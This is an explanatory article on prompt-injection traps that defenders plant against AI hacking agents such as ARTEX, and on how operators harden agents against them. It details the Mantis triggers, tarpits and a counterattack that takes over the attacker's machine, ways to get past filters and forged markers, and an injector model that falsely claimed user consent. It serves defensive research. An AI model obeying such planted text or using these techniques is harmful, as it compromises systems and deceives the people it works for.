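# How long prompt-injection traps will work against AI hacking agents

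## What counter-injection is and what hardening an attacking agent means

Counter-injection is a defense against AI agents that break into computer systems. A defender plants text on a server, in a file or on a login page. The language model driving an intruding agent mistakes the text for an instruction, and the intrusion stops, stalls or goes somewhere harmless. The technique exploits prompt injection, a known weakness of language models. People who run hacking agents can respond by hardening them, which means making them more difficult to mislead.

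Researchers had working prototypes of counter-injection by 2024, but the technique became more important in practice in 2026. In July of that year, a developer called Autumn-27 published ARTEX, an open-source framework for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses). On 13 November the FBI warned that criminals had used ARTEX since at least August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*. The developer had withdrawn the code in October, but copies still circulate, a commercial edition is on sale, and the security company Infrawatch counted more than 130 variants, as Infosecurity Magazine reported later in November.

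### How an attacking agent works

An attacking agent is a language model that uses hacking tools in a loop to attempt a break-in with little human direction. A language model on its own only produces text, so it needs the loop to act. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* describes ARTEX as a harness, meaning software around a model that gives it a command shell, a shared record of discoveries and a planner that splits an intrusion into tasks.

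ARTEX has no model of its own, so the operator, the person or group that runs the agent, chooses one. Harsh Shivam's *ARTEX explained* lists Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, GLM, Grok and Kimi among the options. Operators can also use models whose built-in refusals have been removed.

Microsoft published an analysis of the framework on 25 November 2026. The Japanese outlet @IT summarised it in *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖”*, and the cycle it sets out runs roughly like this:

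1. The operator defines a target. One model breaks the job into goals whose completion the system can check.
2. A planner agent consults the shared record of machines and findings so far, and issues a short attack instruction, which ARTEX calls an "intent".
3. A worker agent carries out the intent with a shell and ordinary attack tools.
4. The tools return text. The worker reads it and writes any new machine or weakness into the shared record.
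5. Each update to the record makes the planner decide again. The cycle repeats until the agents reach the goal or hit a limit, and a reporter agent then writes up the result.

Other systems have the same basic structure. PentestGPT, which Gelei Deng and colleagues first published in 2024, also runs tools and then decides what to try next, according to Help Net Security's *PentestGPT* (2026). *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses the label "Planner-Executor-Perceptor" to review the whole field. One part plans, one acts and one reads the results.

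The amount of human oversight varies. The security company Check Point obtained the databases of ten exposed ARTEX installations, and IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) reports that one campaign had 292 objectives and 400,791 agent messages, with no operator prompt after the initial goals. That is about 1,370 messages per objective, far more than anyone would read. In another campaign, which iTnews covered, a human gave instructions in Mandarin throughout. Still, the typical operator sees a summary and never sees an odd line in a server's reply.

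The fourth step gives the defender an opening. An operator starts out knowing very little about the target and has to learn which software and version it runs, which files exist and whether the password worked. Only the target can provide this information, so the agent has to read tool output, which is the text that scanners, shells and web requests return. The target produces much of that text, including page contents, error messages, file names and configuration files.

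An agent that didn't read the target's replies could only send a fixed list of attacks and hope one worked. Conventional security scanners come close to this, which makes them largely immune to counter-injection. A scanner compares each reply with patterns its programmers wrote, and an English instruction to do something else matches none of them. A language model interprets the reply as language, so it can handle a login page it has never seen before, but it may also follow instructions planted in that page.

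In ARTEX, workers add their findings to a shared record that the planner uses to make its plans. If text on a target misleads one worker into recording a false finding, that entry can in principle redirect workers that never touched the target.

### Prompt injection, with an example

Prompt injection is text placed in what a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. According to the short history in *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026), Perez and Ribeiro published the first academic study of it in 2022, in which a user types the hijacking text directly. A year later, Greshake and colleagues described the indirect form, in which the instruction is in material the model retrieves, such as a web page. Counter-injection is the indirect form with the usual roles reversed, so that the owner of the system under attack writes the text and the intruder's model is the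 target.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, trace prompt injection to the way agents keep everything they read in a single shared memory, the model's context. The context holds the developer's standing instructions, then the user's request, then every piece of tool output. Markers separate these inputs, but the model processes them as one sequence, and nothing enforces a lower rank for text from outside. The model can therefore mistake that text for instructions from the developer or user.

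In December 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that nobody may ever properly fix prompt injection. It compared the problem with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the contents of the form to the database separately, but language models have no such separate channel. In ARTEX, even the operator's own limits on which systems the agents may touch depend on the model's compliance. Shivam reports that these limits consist of configurable rules and instructions, and that CERT-EU, the European Union institutions' cybersecurity service, found no technical enforcement behind them.

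In an invented, harmless example, a bakery hires a tester, who points an agent at the bakery's web shop. The planner's first intent is to find out what software the shop runs. A worker requests the front page, and the server's reply contains a list of breads, a version number in the footer and an extra line with an instruction for automated visitors to read and summarise the opening-hours page before doing anything else.

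All of this enters the model's context just after the planner's intent. If the model treats the reply only as information, it records the version number, and the planner next looks up known weaknesses in that version. If the model follows the extra line, it fetches the bakery's opening hours and summarizes them instead. The server has only answered a request with text, without breaking into anything or running code on the tester's machine. The extra line can redirect the agent because the agent chooses its next step from everything in its context.

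Suppose the bakery drops the extra line and prints a false version number instead. The agent then researches weaknesses in software the bakery does not use. There is no instruction for a defence to find. This is an instruction-free trap, a decoy that misleads or compromises an agent through false facts, wasted work or unsafe files.

### What a defender may want from it

A defender who plants such text may have one of four goals, and some need much more to go right than others.

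Detection is the least demanding goal, because the attacker only has to touch a decoy. A decoy is a fake service, file or credential that no legitimate user needs, so anyone who touches it is probably an intruder. The NCSC observed in November 2026 that attack frameworks "trade stealth for speed" and interact with almost everything they find, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). It added that this may change once someone builds a framework with stealth in mind. The security company Tracebit sells decoy credentials that raise an alarm when used, and in its tests with AI agents the alarm went off in every case, according to Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026). The alarm does not depend on the model obeying anything, so most of an operator's defenses against injection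 don't stop it.

Delay matters because the attacks are quick and leave human responders too little time. Microsoft described intrusions in which a group went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours, and one in which an agent went from searching for leaked credentials to taking data in five minutes. Mantis, a 2024 prototype from George Mason University, kept attacking models busy with a fake target. Evgenios Kornaropoulos, one of its designers, told Dark Reading in *AI About-Face* that a model that believes it is close to success "will keep trying on the same loop".

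Wasted work also costs money. Punto Informatico's *ARTEX è diventato il tool AI preferito dai cybercriminali* points out that decoys can use up an operator's budget for tokens, the units of text that commercial model providers charge for. The sums can be large. The security company CrowdStrike found that ARTEX's planners used about 1.4 billion input tokens in a single intrusion. But the FBI named low cost as one reason operators favour the DeepSeek Flash models, and a cheap model reduces the expense.

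A defender can stop the run in two ways. One is a refusal trigger, a planted string on a forbidden topic that makes the attacking model or its provider end the session, as Tracebit's "context bombs" do. The other is the "fake win" that Microsoft also recommends, which is false evidence that the agent has already succeeded. ARTEX's loop ends when the agents reach the goal, so an agent that accepts the evidence has no reason to continue. This could plausibly work because agents judge their own success poorly. Check Point found some that mistook a successful reply from a server for a successful theft of cryptocurrency, in a campaign that earned its operator nothing. A stop may be temporary, since Check Point also saw an operator switch to more permissive models after the first one's guardrails had triggered.

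Taking control of the attacker's machine is the most demanding goal. @IT's *ARTEXを3分で陥落 AIハッカーを返り討ちにする"ハッカーほいほい"が有能過ぎた* reports that the security company NebuSec ran ARTEX against a set of decoys named ArtexPot. In 33 of 36 runs, NebuSec gained full administrative control of the container, the closed-off software environment in which ARTEX operates. The test covered one version of the framework with two models, and the result came from unsafe files and tools rather than planted instructions. Defenders who strike back this way may break laws against unauthorised access, and the machine may belong to another victim.

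### What hardening means

Hardening covers the changes an operator makes so that an attacking agent is harder to mislead or hijack. Few of the measures began with hackers. Researchers developed them for ordinary assistants that read email or browse the web, and they sort them in several ways. *PromptArmor* (2025), for instance, distinguishes defences that retrain the model, detect injected text, improve the prompt or apply traditional security mechanisms to the system around it. For an operator the choices come down to four, with a fifth that does a different job:

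- Filtering tool output: a separate program or a second model inspects what the target sent and removes anything suspicious before the main model reads it.
- Data-instruction separation: any design meant to let a model use outside text as information without obeying it, for example by marking that text as foreign.
- Verification steps: before the agent acts, something checks the proposed action against the operator's goal, or tests again whether a finding is real.
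- Models trained to resist prompt injection: the developer of the model has done the work, and the operator only has to select it.
- Sandboxing: the agent's tools run in an isolated environment with nothing valuable inside.

Sandboxing limits the damage when an agent is fooled but doesn't make it harder to fool. ARTEX lacks this protection. NebuSec found that its backend, all its workers and every command the model writes run in one container with full administrative rights. The same container holds the operator's keys for paid models, the database credentials and the signing keys for the control console, and nothing restricts its outgoing connections. NebuSec advises developers to process files from a target in disposable sandboxes and keep the secrets elsewhere. An operator who did this would remove most of the value of the fourth aim, but a decoy could still detect, delay or stop the agent.

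The other four measures have drawbacks, which may be worse for a hacking agent than for an office assistant. Wang, Li and colleagues tested eight defences, and none combined trustworthiness, usefulness and speed. Many had looked effective in earlier tests because they suppressed outside text that the agent didn't need for its task. A hacking agent, however, gets nearly everything it needs to know from the target. A filter that discards the bakery's whole front page removes the version number along with the extra line.

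Excessive caution is also a problem. Agents hardened by standard methods can learn to quit whenever data looks suspicious, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026). This is a nuisance in an email assistant, but in an attacking agent it would let the defender achieve the third aim with any decoy that looked suspicious.

On the other hand, an attacking agent's operator can tolerate a higher failure rate than a bank could. A hijacked office assistant does harm by forwarding one confidential file, but an operator whose agent wastes an afternoon loses only that time and may have hundreds of other objectives running. Hardening is therefore useful to an operator if enough agents get past the traps, even if some are still hijacked.

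### The two questions and the three views

This raises the questions of whether the defender's advantage survives once operators adopt these measures, and whether general research on resisting prompt injection helps attacking agents more than it helps defenders. Developers train models to resist injection to protect ordinary users, and an operator can then use the same models in ARTEX. But defenders run agents too, and some of those, such as tools that sift digital evidence after a break-in, read text that an attacker wrote.

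Some argue that the advantage will last because an attacking agent must read its target's text, and no language model reliably distinguishes information from instructions. Others argue that hardening will remove most of the advantage, because the early successes came against agents that nobody had tried to protect. A third view is that planted instructions will become less effective, while traps without instructions will keep working, since even an agent that never obeys its target must still act on the information it gets from the target.

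## The case that the defender's advantage lasts

If no developer can cure the weakness that counter-injection exploits, no operator can buy a model without it. Those who expect the advantage to last can also point to a working prototype. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) reported in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* that their system, Mantis, defeated automated attackers in about 95% of runs.

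### One channel for instructions and data

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, set out the reasoning behind the agency's December 2025 warning. He wrote for security professionals who assume from the name that prompt injection can be fixed the same way as SQL injection.

Separating commands from values works for a database because the engine already handles them differently. A language model only predicts the next token from the tokens so far. In David C's view, training, marking and detection all try to add a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology doesn't make.

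David C prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can usually repair a confused deputy, but he thinks that with a language model they can at best make successful injections rarer and less harmful.

He warns developers against filters that block known bad phrases, because there are endless ways to reword an injection. An operator who screens tool output for the phrases in a published counter-injection tool has the same problem, since a defender can get past the screen by rewording the injection.

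He also passes on a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, a model that reads text from some party should keep only the privileges that party has. An email assistant can still work this way, but an attacking agent can't, because it reads text from the target's owner, and its operator would not give that person a command shell. Under a strict version of the rule, the agent would lose its tools as soon as it read the target's first web page.

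The warning leaves open how often injection will succeed. A defender's traps would be useless against a model that obeys planted text once in ten thousand replies, even though it has the same single channel as a model that obeys every time.

### Why a stricter rule doesn't solve it

In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (May 2026), Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian made the more ambitious argument that separating data from instructions misses much of the problem. Their example is an email that requests a travel refund and mentions that the head of department has approved it. The sentence about the approval gives information and contains no instruction. The agent goes wrong if it believes a false approval or ignores a true one.

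To describe what the agent has to judge, they borrow contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. It holds that the norms of a situation decide whether passing on information is proper. Five things describe the situation: the sender, the receiver, the person whose information it is, the kind of information, and the terms on which it travels, such as consent or legal duty. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same five to an agent's actions. Their argument then goes like this:

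1. An agent can only judge whether an action is proper from the context it sees.
2. An injector who wants a forbidden action works out which context would make that action proper, and writes it into text the agent will read. A forged note from the user would do, or an invented company policy.
3. Where the agent has no way to check the claim, the forgery and the genuine article look the same.
4. If the developer tightens the rule so that the agent ignores such claims, the agent also ignores the true ones, and legitimate work stops.
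5. Even an agent with every fact right still has to decide what the facts justify. An email may say that an important client has been waiting since Monday and may leave. If that is true, a quick reply serves the user. If it is false, the same appeal is the attack.

Suppose two situations look identical to the agent, but an action is right in one and wrong in the other. Because the agent can't tell them apart, it takes the action with the same probability, p, in both. It carries out the attack with probability p in the bad situation and refuses legitimate work with probability 1 − p in the good one. These two error rates add up to 1, so lowering one raises the other, and at least one is 50% or higher whatever rule the agent follows. A rule without randomness is wrong every time in one of the two situations.

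Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state that their proof applies only where such a pair of situations exists, and they don't show that one exists in every deployment. If a trusted check tells the agent which situation it is in, the observations differ and the theorem no longer applies. They expect unverifiable claims to become more common as agents work with less supervision, but the proof doesn't establish this.

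The argument is about office assistants, but it carries over to hacking quite well. Suppose a page on the bakery's server mentions that staff now sign in through an older portal. If a careless employee left the note there, following it is the intruder's best move, but the bakery may have planted it. The wording would be the same either way, and an agent that never acts on such hints will miss real openings. A hacking agent does have an advantage over an email assistant, because it can test many claims by trying them, such as whether a password works. But the defender may only want the agent to run the test, since trying a decoy password sets off an alarm and visiting a false portal uses up time. Because the note gives no instructions, this part of the argument supports instruction-free traps at least as much as counter-injection.

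Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tested an email assistant on 150 tasks in which the user had not authorised it to send anything. An attack succeeded if an incoming email got the assistant to send one anyway. Ordinary emails with a false claim of authority succeeded 0.67% of the time. Then they had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, write the emails. This injector saw the assistant's standing instructions and received feedback from a judge after every attempt. It had three independent tries at each task, with up to 15 versions in each, and succeeded on 96.7% of the tasks, most often by forging an earlier message from the user inside a quoted thread. Step 5 has weaker support. Emails that were supposed to rely on persuasion alone rarely succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their success rate reached 79% against GPT-5.2, but the injector sometimes broke its rules by claiming that the user had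 agreed.

Some measures an operator might adopt did poorly. Two detectors from Meta did about as well as a coin toss at separating emails that falsely claimed authority from nearly identical emails that made no such claim. When the email claimed authority, Meta's SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 trained to resist prompt injection, sent unauthorised emails in 88% of cases, compared with 54% for the original model. The gap was about as large for emails without the claim, so the training seems to have made the model more likely to send emails in general. This was one training method on one task, whose instructions allowed the assistant to act when it judged this appropriate, but it does show that resistance to crude injections need not extend to plausible lies.

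### The agent has to keep reading

The developer of an office assistant can isolate its decisions from outside content and accept that it will be somewhat less useful. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian object that such an assistant would ignore a genuine approval, but it could still do a fair amount of its work with what the user supplies. The developer of an attacking agent doesn't have this option, because the agent depends on the target for nearly everything it knows.

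Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese built Mantis on this fact. They treat a server's reply as a way for the defender to communicate with the agent. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) makes the same point more generally, saying that the documents, prompts and tool outputs an agent reads shape its decisions, so a defender can attack the agent itself.

Mayoral-Vilches, Rynning and Pornillos (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, had servers send hijacking text to AI security agents and reported that all 14 variants of the attack worked. They compare prompt injection with cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets a stranger plant code in a web page and that troubled web applications for decades. The comparison supports the view that counter-injection will work for a long time, though perhaps for a different reason than they intend. David C lists cross-site scripting, along with SQL injection,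 among the flaws that have a proper fix. It lasted because so many developers didn't apply the fix. Operators could be just as careless for years, regardless of the theory about single channels.

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher quoted by Help Net Security, says that once a system feeds untrusted data to a model, "the untrusted data influences the output". That is hard to dispute, but a defender needs the data to hinder the agent, and some data helps it, such as the version number on the bakery's front page.

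### How Mantis works

Mantis is the most complete attempt to turn that influence into control. It assumes a defender who knows neither which model is attacking nor which weakness in the real system the agent will find. The defender therefore can't patch the weakness in time and has to manipulate the agent before it gets there.

Mantis first uses decoys to attract the attacker, running fake services beside the real ones. The main tests used two: a file server that lets anyone log in anonymously, and a web login page that has an obvious SQL injection flaw and shows a database error. Both are common in the hacking exercises that models have read about in training. The designers wanted the decoys to be more tempting than anything real, and they compare them to the exaggerated signals that some animals prefer to natural ones. Mantis can also hide text in a decoy's description of itself hinting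 that the service is vulnerable.

Mantis injects its prompt only after an agent exploits a decoy. Breaking into a decoy shows hostile intent, so Mantis is unlikely to disrupt honest visitors. Its designers also found that agents are easier to steer once they have made some progress and are busy finishing the job.

The decoy's next reply then carries the injection. It consists of an "execution trigger", a phrase that gets the model to act on what follows, and "target instructions", which tell it what to do. Older injections usually told a model to forget its previous instructions. Mantis had more success with triggers that fit the agent's goal, congratulating it on nearly succeeding and offering the last step. Mantis picks one of these at random from a pool written by hand. Terminals and browsers don't display the text, so a human intruder reading the same reply sees nothing odd.

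The instructions are meant either to delay the agent or to counterattack. To delay it, they send it into what the designers call a tarpit, a fake file system in which every folder opens onto more folders with names that suggest backups or credentials. Each listing repeats the instruction to keep looking. Mantis can also make the listings enormous, so that the agent's operator pays for the model to read them. To counterattack, the instructions get the agent to run a command that gives the defender control of the machine the agent works from. Models tended to refuse commands whose purpose was plain, so the designers disguised the purpose.

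### What the tests found

The designers tested Mantis against all three attacking agents whose code they could find publicly: PentestGPT, AutoPenAgent and HackingBuddyGPT. PentestGPT then only advised a human, so they added a module that turned its advice into commands. The agents ran on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, except HackingBuddyGPT, which the designers could run only on OpenAI's models.

The targets were three machines from Hack The Box, a training site for hackers, all rated "very easy". Each had a service with weak or missing login checks, and the agent succeeded if it retrieved a secret string. This defence is harder to make work on easy machines, because an agent that can break into the real service in a few moves has few chances to encounter a decoy. Without the defence, breaking into a machine took 5.6 actions on average, and PentestGPT retrieved the string in at least 90% of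 runs.

The main results for Mantis cover 45 combinations of agent, model, machine, decoy and defensive aim. Each was run ten times, with a limit of 30 rounds per attack, for a total of 450 defended runs. The defender won only if the agent failed to find the secret string and also did what the injection was meant to make it do. Mantis succeeded in about 95.4% of runs, and the attackers in fewer than 3%. With the file-server decoy and the counterattack, the trap worked on PentestGPT and AutoPenAgent in all 120 of their runs.

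Most of the failures happened because the agent botched its attack on the decoy web page and moved on to the real service, so it never received the injection. Agents that received it nearly always followed it, and the designers never saw one try to leave the tarpit.

Some results are weaker than the headline result. On two harder machines the agent went after the decoy every time, but it had also failed every undefended attempt, so Mantis prevented no successful attacks there. The web decoy's counterattack worked on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, in eight runs out of ten. How much the tarpit cost an attacker depended heavily on how the agent handled long replies. HackingBuddyGPT cut them off at a fixed length, which kept its bill low although nobody had designed it with tarpits in mind.

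The designers of Mantis acknowledged that an operator who knows the system can tell the agent to avoid Mantis's decoys, or can filter out the triggers in its default pool. They accepted that sandboxing and the law limit the counterattack. They also wrote that the whole approach depends on whether attackers can modify their models to resist injection, and they left open whether someone might build protection specifically for hacking agents.

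Their fallback claim is that defences like Mantis would still force operators to put a human back into the loop, which raises the cost of each attack and limits how many they can run. That follows only if a human has to do the checking, and a second model might be able to do it. In *Prompt Injection Defenses Against LLM Cyberattacks* (Schneier on Security, 2024), the security writer Bruce Schneier wrote, "This isn't the solution, of course", but said it "could be part of a solution".

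### Finding the injection in advance

All of these numbers come from 2024 agents and models, which nobody had hardened. The theoretical arguments are supposed to extend the result to better ones. They make a good argument that for almost any agent there is some text that would hijack it. But a defender needs a stronger claim, that a text written before the attack will hijack an agent the defender has never seen, on the first try.

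The high success rates come from injectors that got many attempts. The email injector could write up to 45 versions for each task, and its starting instructions already described whose words the assistant trusted most. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for injection defences, the injector doesn't know which defence it faces but improves its text based on the outcomes it observes. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) found that a capable automated injector still reliably tricks models that earlier tests had rated robust, but its tests were adaptive too. Mantis's designers had a similar advantage, since they chose their style of trigger by trying it on attacking agents they could watch.

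A real defender sees only the requests that arrive and any commands the agent runs on the defender's own machine. The defender cannot see the agent's instructions, its reasoning or the filters between the server's reply and the model. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), who include two of Mantis's three designers, call this position "blind and passive" in *Say Shibboleth*.

They also ran the most direct test of how well an off-the-shelf injection now works. Five models, including Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, attacked a server that carried an injection from a 2024 benchmark. The team changed only the injection's goal, which was now to make the agent report which model it was. No agent gave its real name in 30 runs. The agents sent something to the address in the injection 27 times, but it was blank, a placeholder, or a false name that the injection had suggested.

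The planted text therefore still changed what the agents did, but it didn't achieve the defender's aim. The team checked 21 injection runs to see whether the agents noticed the text. Every agent identified it as a prompt injection during the attack, and 12 then called the server a trap because of it. They carried on attacking and told their operator. Someone who injects an email assistant can try again with another email, but a defender whose decoy has alerted the operator may have spoiled every other decoy on the network.

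This was not a fair test of Mantis. The injection was generic and untuned, and the agents met it before they had broken into anything, so it lacked the momentum that Mantis relies on. In *AgentSnare*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report broader evidence that points the same way. They placed 13 fixed deceptions of six kinds, including prompt injections, in front of six newer models and measured the share of an agent's steps that each deception affected. The average was below 20%. That average combines injections with false files and other lures, so it doesn't show how well the injections worked by themselves.

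Defenders can close part of the gap by renting the same commercial models and downloading the same frameworks as the operators, then tuning an injection for as long as they like before planting it. The best evidence that this could work comes from Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, who took the emails that had succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and sent them unchanged to other models. The emails worked on 92.6% of tasks with Gemini 3 Pro, 89.3% with GPT-5.2 and 63.3% with GPT-5.4. But the test kept the email task and changed only the model, while a defender would face changes in the model, the operator's instructions, the framework and the filters all at once.

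Rehearsal would be more useful if the defender knew which model the attacker was using. Mantis's designers suggested in 2024 that a defender could identify the model with LLMmap, a tool that questions a model and analyzes its answers, and then choose a trigger suited to it. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues now rule this out for attacking agents, because a blind defender can neither question the model nor read its answers. They instead built decoy services that release credentials only after a visitor names its model and writes a few lines of text. From the name and the writing style, they picked the right model out of 15 in 90% to 92% of runs on two such services.

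An operator can also try to hide which model an agent runs on. When the team told agents to give a false name, accuracy at identifying the model on one service fell to 8%. It recovered to 79% once the team ignored names it had no writing samples for and went by writing style instead. A defender can therefore often identify the model even when the agent lies about it, but the operator's instructions and filters remain unknown.

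Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues doubt that better tuning would preserve counter-injection in its present form. They expect an injection optimised for a blind defender to resemble their own decoys, which are requests that form part of the service's normal procedure. The agent must answer these requests to reach its goal, and they contain no instruction addressed to a model.

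## The case that hardening removes the advantage

Mantis defeated agents that nobody had tried to protect, and most published hacking frameworks still had no reported protection two years later. *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (T Y and Nath, 2026) rates 20 frameworks on their exposure to text that manipulates a model while it runs. Fifteen got the highest rating, meaning direct exposure with no reported protection. Only one, ARACNE, got credit for defences aimed at prompt injection. The ratings are based on published designs, not on test attacks, but they suggest that the early successes of counter-injection show how well it works when operators do nothing to protect their agents.

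Before an attack, an operator can download the published traps, run the agent against them and adjust the agent until the traps stop working.

### A warning in the agent's instructions

The easiest hardening measure to add is a sentence that tells the agent to expect tricks. Heckel (2024) tested it in *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats*, a master's dissertation at Cambridge. His agent was a language model with a network scanner, a Linux terminal, a standard attack toolkit and a way to wait for slow commands. It faced a vulnerable machine with a decoy beside it. The decoy ran SSH, a remote login service, but accepted no logins. Heckel put the planted text in its banner, the line a server sends to identify itself, so the agent read the text as soon as its scanner checked which software was running.

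He wrote three texts. One told the agent to stop because its conduct was malicious, and another told it to run a command. The third falsely claimed that the machine had a weakness and pointed to a script for exploiting it. The script instead opened the agent's own machine to the defender. Heckel tried each text three times on each of three models, with and without a warning that the scan results might contain a prompt injection. Two of the models, Llama 405B and Mistral Large 2, are open-weight, so anyone can download them, while GPT-4o is available only through its developer's service. The table gives the number of runs out of three in which each text worked.

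| Planted text | Agent warned? | Llama 405B | Mistral Large 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order to stop | No | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Order to stop | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain command | No | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Plain command | Yes | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Fake exploit | No | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Fake exploit | Yes | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The plain command worked every time on every unwarned model. After the warning, GPT-4o resisted it in all three runs, but the two open-weight models never did. GPT-4o still downloaded and ran the fake exploit every time, warned or not. A warned agent may treat an order from the target as an attack but still act on a tip about a weakness, because it is looking for weaknesses.

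Llama did better against the fake exploit because it tended to read the script after downloading it and used up its allowed steps before running anything. These runs would still have served a defender who only wanted delay.

Three runs per cell are too few to show much. A text that works half the time will succeed in all three runs one time in eight, and fail in all three just as often. If the warning had made no difference to GPT-4o, the three successes would still all have fallen in the unwarned runs one time in 20, and Heckel made nine such comparisons. It is therefore plausible, but not established, that the warning protected GPT-4o.

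Pooled across models, the plain command worked in all nine unwarned runs. If its true success rate had been 70% on every model, that would happen only about 4% of the time, so it was a strong trap against the agents of 2024. It also worked in all six warned runs on the open-weight models, which would have a one-in-64 chance of happening if the warning had cut its success rate to 50%. The experiment therefore gives decent evidence that a warning didn't protect those two models, but weak evidence on how much it helped GPT-4o.

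A larger test found a much bigger effect, though for recognising decoys rather than resisting injections. In *Rouxii*, Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026) compared agents that differed only in their prompts. One group got a plain brief, and the other also got a list of the giveaways of known decoy programs and a rule for judging them. Across 1,544 attack reports with three models, the plain agents correctly identified 19% of the decoys and the informed agents 97%. The informed agents mistook the real service for a decoy only 0.7% of the time. Both groups came across the giveaways about equally often, so the plain agents had the evidence but didn't read it as a sign of deception.

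The decoys were open-source programs, and researchers had already published the signs that give them away. The operator would have no such list of signs for a newly written decoy. Suspicion may also slow attackers down. Cordeiro and colleagues cite the Tularosa study of 130 professional human attackers, in which those who knew that deception might be present made less progress and spent more effort, even when they couldn't pick out the decoys. AI agents may not react the same way, but an agent that double-checks every lead will also spend more steps.

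Some researchers now assume by default that an attacking agent has been warned about traps. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026), a study of decoys, instructs every attacking agent to be sceptical of conveniently placed shortcuts and to check them against the application, even in runs without decoys.

### Filtering and rewriting what the target sends

A filter sits between the agent's tools and its model. The crudest filters compare each tool reply with a list of known phrases. *PromptArmor* uses a second language model to decide whether a reply contains an injected instruction and to copy out the offending passage. Ordinary code then finds that passage in the reply, allowing for small differences in spacing and punctuation, and deletes it before the agent's model reads the rest. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection, includes a defence in which a model paraphrases the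 whole of each reply and leaves out anything that resembles a command.

Filters should stop most of the counter-injections that anyone can download, because those texts give a model orders that don't belong in a file listing or a login page. Hiding the text from people doesn't help the defender get it past a filter, which receives the same raw reply as the agent.

Text that suits the agent's task is harder to catch. The second model in PromptArmor looks partly for a mismatch between the text and what the user asked for. That works when an assistant told to pay a bill finds a request to send money elsewhere. But Mantis's offer of the last step and Heckel's fake exploit both fit the task of an agent told to break in. A false version number contains nothing for a filter to remove. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which tested an injector that could learn from its failures, an injection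 got past a GPT-4o filter that strips instruction-like text.

The second model can also fall into the trap. A refusal trigger that stops the agent's model may stop the filter's model first, if both come from the same provider.

Filtering adds only modestly to the cost of running an agent, because the agent's model rereads its whole context at every step, while the filter needs to read each reply only once. But an operator can't save much by choosing a tiny filter, because very small models make too many errors. PromptArmor tested Qwen3 models of several sizes. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), wrongly flagged 63% of the clean replies. When it reasoned before answering, it instead missed 76% of the injections. The version with 32 billion parameters made almost no errors of either kind.

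The bigger problem with filtering is that the agent loses findings. *VeriGrey* (2026), a study of ways to test agents, includes a defence in which a small classifier reads every reply and aborts the run if it detects an injection. With this defence and no injections present, the agents' success at ordinary tasks fell from 85.0% to 50.4%. Some of that loss comes from aborting runs, which PromptArmor avoids by removing only the suspicious passage. However, legitimate text on a target often reads like an instruction, and much of it is useful to an intruder, including setup guides, notes to staff and error messages that recommend a command. A filter could delete a note on how to restart the backup server, for example, and the agent would miss a lead.

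Rewriting is worse suited to hacking than to tasks like reading email, where a paraphrase usually does the same job as the original. A hacking agent depends on exact strings, such as passwords and file paths, which are useless once paraphrased.

T Y and Nath argue that the problem is more than poor tuning, because existing guardrails assume a human supervisor, a single exchange, trusted input and text-only output. A hacking agent meets none of these assumptions. This is a fair objection to using a chatbot's filter unchanged, but it doesn't show that nobody can build a filter for hacking agents.

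### Marking outside text as untrusted

Marking leaves the target's text in place and labels it. *INFUSE* uses a version that labels the source before and after each reply, then adds a line forbidding the model to follow instructions in untrusted data. A related defence puts the operator's task in brackets at the start, tells the model to obey only the bracketed text, and repeats this reminder after every reply.

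An operator has no reason not to add these delimiters. When Wang and colleagues added them to an agent for their review of injection defences, its runs took 94% as long as without them, so there was no noticeable delay. The delimiters mark text without deleting any of it, so no findings are lost.

Labeling untrusted text with delimiters should help most against text that pretends to come from the operator. In practice the benefit is small. On PromptArmor's benchmark, delimiters cut the success rate of injections only from 54.5% to 51.5%. According to *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026), the label is also text, and the model processes it like any other text.

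Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning concluded in *Cybersecurity AI* that labels can even backfire. CAI, the open-source hacking framework they attacked, already wrapped replies from servers in a marker telling the model to treat them as data, and they concluded that the model took this marker as a sign that the content was trustworthy. The log supports a simpler explanation, that the agent ignored the marker and thought it had found a weakness. Some of their planted texts also contained a forged closing marker, so that the instruction seemed to come after the data had ended. An operator can prevent this forgery by changing the marker unpredictably, as one design in Wang and colleagues' review does, because a defender who can't see the agent's prompt then can't copy the marker.

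### Checking commands before they run

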